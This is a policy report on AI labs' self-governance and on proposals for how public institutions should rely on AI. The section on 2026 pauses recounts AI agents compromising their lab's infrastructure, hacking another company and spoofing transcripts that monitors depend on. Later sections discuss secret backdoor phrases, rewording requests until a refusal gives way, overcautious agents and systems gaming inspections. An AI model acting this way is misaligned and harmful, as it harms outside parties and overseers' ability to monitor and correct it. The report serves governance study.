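Safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the part used for AI-led research. Anthropic says these figures are conservative because work that served safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. An outsider can't tell whether 6% is enough without knowing how much computing power the safety teams asked for and didn't get.

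### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. The agents had also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Some research continued. Most of the computing power used for its Astra models in this period went to testing the new safeguards.

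On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. It required staff to run the model in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. From these percentages one can work out roughly what happened to the total, setting Astra's earlier share at 100:

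| Computing power | Before | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

The total fell by only about 2%. If only Astra was dangerous, this was a success, because OpenAI restricted the risky model and lost little research. But a pause meant to give safety research time to catch up would achieve much less if the company used the spare computing power to develop other models. Anyone negotiating a pause with a laboratory would need to settle what it may do with that computing power.

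OpenAI has the power to stop training and used it quickly, whereas Robodebt's managers carried on for years after lawyers had warned them. But OpenAI itself decided what the July pause would cover, when it would end, and whether to pause training again in the autumn, which it did.

### How soon outsiders found out

On 26 August, 37 days after the shutdown, METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, and that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. Monitors that rely on transcripts could therefore miss what agents have done. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and promised to publish such reports regularly.

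In its first Risk Report, in February, Anthropic overlooked a gap in the safeguards on platforms where outside contractors help to train its models. The company later raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In April an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors on the same platforms were using models without permission. Anthropic confirmed this, but the contractors had already had access for several weeks.

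METR's doubts about the models Anthropic had in July became public almost four months later. Such delays matter more as research speeds up. If Anthropic is really improving its models at twice the old rate, a four-month delay now covers as much progress as an eight-month delay did before.

### What outside evaluators can and can't do

METR had more access to Anthropic than outsiders usually get. It saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such reviews, but companies give it access and free use of their models (METR's *Featured Research*). It also needs their permission to conduct further reviews, which could make an evaluator reluctant to offend them.

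METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued in a statement that the details were commercially valuable and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement.

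That may be true, but it only justifies keeping the details from rivals and the general public. Bank examiners, for example, routinely read confidential records. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi, who wants development to stop, similarly suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report.

An earlier METR pilot with several companies was even easier to leave. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

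Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic promised in September to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. Evaluators who work inside a company every day might notice a problem that nobody thought to mention to a visitor, but they might also grow close to their colleagues and come to share their view of delays. The pledge concerns what evaluators may see, so if they find a dangerous training run, they will still need an executive to stop it unless the companies also give them that power.

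Companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but they can abandon it if it becomes expensive. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and a legal duty is harder to escape, although an audit requirement is not a power to halt training. If Anthropic kept up the pace METR estimated, it would make more than two years' worth of progress at the old rate before 2028.

### Should laboratories judge their own risks?

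The companies' best argument is that they see problems first. McCandlish pointed out that most frontier research happens inside the laboratories, and a government inspector could not have known about Anthropic's unreleased models without Anthropic's help. OpenAI could restrict Astra on preliminary evidence because its staff had tested the model before release. A rule requiring an outside body to confirm the danger first would have delayed the restriction.

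But early knowledge doesn't always lead to accurate reports. METR's review of Anthropic's February report (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also judged that the August report "overall understates" how fast research was accelerating, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Together with the error about the contractors' platforms, that makes three known errors, all of which made the risks look smaller. They may have been honest mistakes, and three is too few to prove a pattern. The August claim may even have been technically correct, because if AI supplied 80% of a doubling, it made research about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double.

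A laboratory could also be tempted to exaggerate its progress rather than play it down. Shortly before selling shares, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, and some investors may well pay more for a company whose models speed up its own research.

Competition affects what a laboratory does even when the laboratory judges the risk correctly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, while METR was collecting evidence that his company was speeding up. Anthropic had already declined to commit to stopping alone because that would mainly change who leads, according to The State of AI. The company wanted a verifiable agreement among several leading laboratories. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, has condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

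Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. But each of its competitors can make the same argument, and if they all do, no company will pause, even when its staff notice the danger early.

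## Rival proposals for how far institutions should rely on AI

Public institutions face competitive pressure to use AI because the companies they regulate already use it, though this pressure is weaker than the pressure on AI laboratories. Some scholars want civic institutions to resist AI, while others want governments to adopt it sooner. A third group would accept it under certain conditions, for example if people stay responsible for its work or if the AI refuses to break the law.

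### The case for resisting AI

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the press. By "institution" they mean the norms and values that people share in a field such as medicine or education. Hospitals and universities are organisations that put those norms into practice. A hospital could therefore report better results while medicine, in this sense, declined. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

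1. Civic institutions depend on expertise that people pass on over generations, on procedures that leave room for reflection and dissent, and on relationships between people.
2. AI systems, by design, take over people's thinking, shorten decisions and adapt to each user, which weakens all of these.
3. Institutions that lose them also lose their legitimacy and their ability to adapt.
4. We should therefore treat AI as a threat to the survival of civic institutions.

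The second premise has some support. The accountants at AccComp stopped keeping up with the tax rules once a program applied them, and Robodebt removed the officers who might have noticed that a debt made no sense. But Hartzog and Silbey's claim is about how AI is built, which is harder to defend than a claim about how people have used it. In the Turkish maths experiment, a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided harming students' learning. If a different design can prevent the damage, institutions have a reason to choose their tools carefully rather than refuse them all.

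Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. According to his abstract, in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, they seem to be comparing it with institutions that work as they should. Many people who need a lawyer, for example, can't get one, so for them the relevant comparison is between imperfect AI and no help.

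In an invented example, 100 tenants face eviction and only ten have lawyers. A tenant raises the right defence 90% of the time with a lawyer, 60% with AI and 30% alone. Without AI, 36 of the 100 would raise it. If the 90 without lawyers used AI, 63 would. Even if AI also replaced the ten lawyers, 60 would.

Hartzog and Silbey could answer that this covers only the first year. If AI replaces the lawyers, fewer young people will learn to argue a case, and eventually there may be nobody left to notice when the AI's usual defence is wrong or to persuade a court to accept a new one. Early results can't settle the dispute, because the losses they fear would take longer to appear than Perlman's gains.

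Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, compares Perlman's approach to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He compares Hartzog and Silbey's to the precautionary principle, which favours avoiding a catastrophic and irreversible risk even when its size is uncertain. He also doubts that AI started the decline of institutions, and describes it as an accelerant poured over a house already on fire. His example is from 2020, before today's chatbots, when reporters at the New York Times attacked the paper's opinion editor and the publisher gave way to staff who, in his view, had no say in the matter.

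If Horwitz is right, keeping AI out would not save these institutions but might still slow their decline. But the precautionary principle doesn't clearly favour resistance, because a government that refuses AI may also lose abilities that are hard to rebuild.

### The case for adopting AI sooner

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies and that the gap will probably widen. Agencies have few technical staff, slow purchasing rules, old computer systems and little reward for taking risks. She argues that a government that falls far enough behind will be unable to supervise AI companies, respond to crises that AI causes, or resist groups that use AI to gain money and influence.

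Even a constant delay in adopting AI can become a bigger handicap. Suppose the length of task that AI can do doubles every year and government agencies are always two years behind companies. When companies can automate four-hour tasks, agencies can automate one-hour tasks. Three years later, companies can automate 32-hour tasks and agencies can automate eight-hour tasks, so the difference has grown from three hours to 24.

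In one of the two bad outcomes Vaintrob describes, state capacity collapses because agencies never catch up. AI companies may then take increasingly important actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise. She suggests preparing substitutes for the federal government, including independent auditors, AI governance bodies in other countries and safety agreements with the companies.

In the other outcome, the government adopts AI slowly until a crisis or a change of political priorities makes it rush. By then the systems will be more powerful and fewer companies may sell them, so officials will have more to test, less time to test it and less bargaining power. To prepare, she would assemble teams of experts who could join agencies at short notice, and write procedures for introducing AI quickly but safely.

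Vaintrob's premise about slow adoption has become weaker since she wrote in April 2025. Agencies now list far more uses of AI in their inventories, probably in part because reporting has improved. But they have advertised few jobs for AI specialists, and the IRS has lost many of its own. Using more AI with fewer people to check it has some of the dangers of her rushed scenario, even without a crisis.

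The main objection to Vaintrob's proposal is that adoption creates dependence. She accepts that this dependence could weaken the government's oversight of AI companies, especially if only a few companies sell the best systems. For example, a regulator might use one company's model to read every company's safety reports. If the regulator found that model dangerous, it would have to choose between suspending the model and continuing its own work. Vaintrob would separate the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it, and keep qualified staff ready to take over if a system fails.

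Her argument also supports some kinds of adoption much better than others. To supervise AI companies, a government needs people who can test models and the computing power to do it. Automating claims at a benefits office may save money, but it adds little to the government's ability to supervise those companies. Agencies can also learn about AI without depending on it, for instance by running a model on old cases while staff decide the new ones. Such trials might not prepare an agency to use AI at full scale in an emergency, so Vaintrob would probably want the agencies that matter most for security to go further.

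### Keeping people responsible

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reject calls to keep AI out of government. They argue that a public body is legitimate only if people can trace responsibility for its decisions to officials who ultimately answer to elected representatives. Holding someone responsible works because the prospect of a penalty can change their behaviour. An AI system can also respond to penalties, but its developers or operators can remove that response at any time, so responsibility has to stay with people.

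When people wrongly treat the system as responsible, the result is what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", where nobody answers for the decision. They blame ethics sinks on the design of the institution and its technology, and think that an agency can avoid them by meeting three conditions:

- Clear and just lines of accountability lead to people.
- People can verify that the system works correctly.
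- The AI does not impair either of the bureaucracy's aims, which are to carry out the law faithfully and to keep the state stable over the long term.

Officials can meet the second condition without understanding how a model works internally. For example, if a system highlights where two documents conflict, an official can check the result by reading them. The third condition is partly about keeping a variety of people. In an office of 100 officials with different moral views, somebody may question a bad instruction, but this is less likely if one model handles every case. Schmitz and Bryson also want enough staff to absorb crises and turnover.

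They don't estimate what this would cost. A rough estimate is possible using the imaginary benefits office from the start of this report, which issues 20,000 AI-prepared decisions a month for $2,000. Each employee again costs $50 an hour and has 125 hours a month.

| Work | Hours a month | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Check a random tenth of decisions for half an hour each | 1,000 | 8 |
| Hear appeals from one person in 20, at two hours each | 2,000 | 16 |
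| Decide 1,000 claims by hand to keep skills alive | 1,000 | 8 |
| Test the system and its updates | 500 | 4 |
| Total | 4,500 | 36 |

These 36 people would cost $225,000 a month, more than 100 times as much as the AI. But deciding every claim by hand and hearing the same number of appeals would take 22,000 hours and cost $1.1 million. The office could therefore pay for serious checking and still save almost four-fifths, though a minister who looked only at the price of the AI might expect to save much more.

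Preparing for a crisis is harder. If the AI failed and the 36 staff dropped all their other work, they could decide at most 4,500 claims a month by hand, less than a quarter of the total. The office would need many more people, or a plan to pay the most urgent claimants first and let the others wait.

Verification is also harder than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They argue that it is always feasible if people can read both the laws that go into a bureaucracy and the decisions that come out. Anyone could read a Robodebt demand, but finding out that it was wrong required the person's pay records. When a lender refuses a loan, people may never find out whether that was the right decision. An agency that took the second condition seriously would have to collect much more evidence or leave AI out of some of the work it most wants to automate.

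An agency might instead satisfy the first condition only on paper, by putting an official's name on each decision without giving the official time to examine it. Schmitz and Bryson warn against using overseers as "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for people who take the blame for a system they could not control. Under their framework, this would be a failure. The framework shows that AI can be used legitimately, but agencies under pressure to save money may not choose to pay for what that requires.

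### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Officials can also refuse to carry out a decision. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) fear that governments will lose this check on power if AI agents replace officials. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some may refuse, partly because they could go to prison. An AI agent has no such fear, and if its makers train it only to be loyal, it may break the law whenever this helps the person it serves. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen".

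Current AI systems can read laws and reason about them with some reliability. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that AI agents in high-stakes government work should have to refuse illegal actions, whoever orders them. This requirement would cover core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but not necessarily every regulation. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that Congress could make funding for government AI agents conditional on agencies first proving, through specified tests, that the agents follow the law.

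They give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's sight. Under US law, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the statute covers only a "person", the state in the example is immune, and the medical staff did not know the note was false. An agent that reliably followed the law would not have forged the note.

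Changing liability law could give the prisoner compensation without changing the AI. However, it would not save the prisoner's sight, and it might not deter a leader who expects to control the courts. The case for refusal is therefore strongest where a remedy would come too late.

#### Who interprets the law

An AI agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them in thousands of cases. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule, ignoring the chance of events like a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. But some rules that bind the government rarely or never come before a court. The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and it is unclear whether Congress could require agents to disregard them. If agents had to accept them, a president could remove an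 agent's objection to an order by declaring the order lawful.

Robodebt shows how much it matters whose interpretation of the law an AI agent follows. If an agent responsible for raising the debts had followed the department's own legal advice in 2017, it would have carried on. An agent that predicted how a court would rule might have refused long before the 2019 declaration, because several tribunal members had already rejected income averaging.

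Giving courts the final word creates another risk, because one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every government agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges settle such disputes. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without trying to establish a consensus.

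#### Who controls the refusal

Whoever can retrain or replace an agent can change what it refuses to do. If the agency has that power, its leaders can remove a refusal before giving an order the agent would have refused. If the supplier has it, a private company sets limits on the state, which is what Hegseth objected to in the dispute over Claude. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling in that dispute, a supplier of law-following AI might count as a supply chain risk, unless a statute required the refusals.

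O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also warn of a "backdoor", such as a secret phrase that switches off an AI agent's legal constraints. An independent body could test every version of an agent and approve any changes, much as a bank's validators do with a credit model. The body would need access to secret systems to do this for military and intelligence agents.

A refusal also offers less protection if the official can ask again. Suppose an agent refuses an unlawful order 95% of the time, and an official tries 20 different wordings on fresh copies of it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one copy obeys is about 64%. A human official who refuses can remember the request and warn colleagues. An agent's refusals would need to be reported automatically to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, to have a similar effect.

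O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection may be that these tests would slow the government's adoption of AI, which is Vaintrob's concern. They hope to design requirements that avoid this, but have not yet done so. An overcautious agent could also refuse lawful orders. If it blocked a claimant's benefit, the claimant would need a person to overrule it.

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to have legal duties without legal rights, which Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers their central innovation. Schmitz and Bryson's argument raises a different problem for this proposal. If no penalty can deter an agent, giving it a duty could create an ethics sink, with officials blaming the agent for breaking the law. The proposals are compatible if the duty serves as a standard for designing the agent and specific people are accountable when the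 agent falls short of it.

### Authority whose reasoning nobody can follow

People can't tell whether an agent has obeyed the law or done its job properly unless they can judge what it did. Such judgments may become impossible if AI systems grow much more capable than the people who oversee them. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks what would then remain of the usual justifications for authority. He finds Joseph Raz's the most promising, which holds that an authority is justified if it helps people act on reasons they already have.

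According to Rost, Raz's view requires that people be able to judge an authority's record, but not that they understand how the authority reasons.

For example, farmers who share an underground water supply might let an AI system decide when each of them may pump. They already have a reason not to drain the supply. If the water lasts longer than in a similar valley without the system, they have grounds to follow the system's instructions even if none of them understands its calculations.

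That justification weakens if the system manages every valley, because the farmers then have nothing to compare it with. It also weakens if the system can predict which wells the inspectors will measure and keep only those full. More generally, Rost writes that a very capable system may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and that it may shape the measures people use to judge it. People might also need the system's help to know whether they are measuring the right things.

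Even a good record would not satisfy everyone. Rost cites David Estlund's argument that knowing more than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. He also cites Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if they live under a power they can't effectively contest, however kindly it treats them. On Pettit's view, the farmers would need a way to challenge the system's decisions even if it gave them plenty of water.

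Rost distinguishes reasoning that somebody hides from reasoning that humans couldn't follow even with full access. US courts have used a sentencing tool called COMPAS, whose developer kept its method secret. Disclosing the method would help because COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, but disclosure would not help if a tool's method were beyond human understanding.

He argues that safeguards which normally work separately could fail together in that situation. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and replace the leadership. All these checks would be weaker for a system far more capable than its overseers, because each relies on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance.

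One might object that Rost has guaranteed this result by applying democratic standards to a system he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions, and the extreme case reveals an assumption that political theorists rarely state. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but it doesn't show that such a system will exist.

#### Which safeguards weaken first

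In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) looks for early signs of the problem in six existing arrangements: sentencing tools in US courts, US regulation of AI medical devices, the EU's AI Act, international nuclear inspections (which some people propose as a model for AI), the UK's AI Security Institute, and the AI laboratories' voluntary commitments. He rates each on six requirements as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The table shows how many arrangements he rates as strained or failing.

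| Requirement | What it means | Strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Non-domination | People can contest decisions that affect them | 5 |
| Legitimacy | Decisions have public reasons that people could accept | 4 |
| Accountability | A forum can get information, ask questions and impose consequences | 3 |
| Corrigibility | Outsiders can correct or stop the system | 3 |
| Resilience | The arrangement can survive failures | 3 |
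| Subsidiarity | The lowest capable level of government decides | 1 |

Rost argues that people need to understand a decision to accept its reasons or contest it, whereas a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system. Accountability depends on both understanding and power. A forum needs to understand the information it receives, but it can impose a penalty without that understanding. This suggests that explanation and questioning will weaken before sanctions do, although a forum that can't judge the conduct may punish the wrong thing.

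The explanation is more convincing than the counts. Changing one rating would put legitimacy level with accountability, corrigibility and resilience. Rost made all the ratings himself, using his own framework, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis for others to test. He accepts that he can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. The laboratories' commitments, for example, both cover the most capable systems and are voluntary. He rated the laboratories' accountability as failing partly because nobody outside verified their reports, but METR has since done some outside checking of Anthropic.

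If Rost is right, institutions should rely on the most capable systems only where people can measure the results independently, and should keep the power to switch those systems off. But switching a system off is hard if the institution can't do its work without it.
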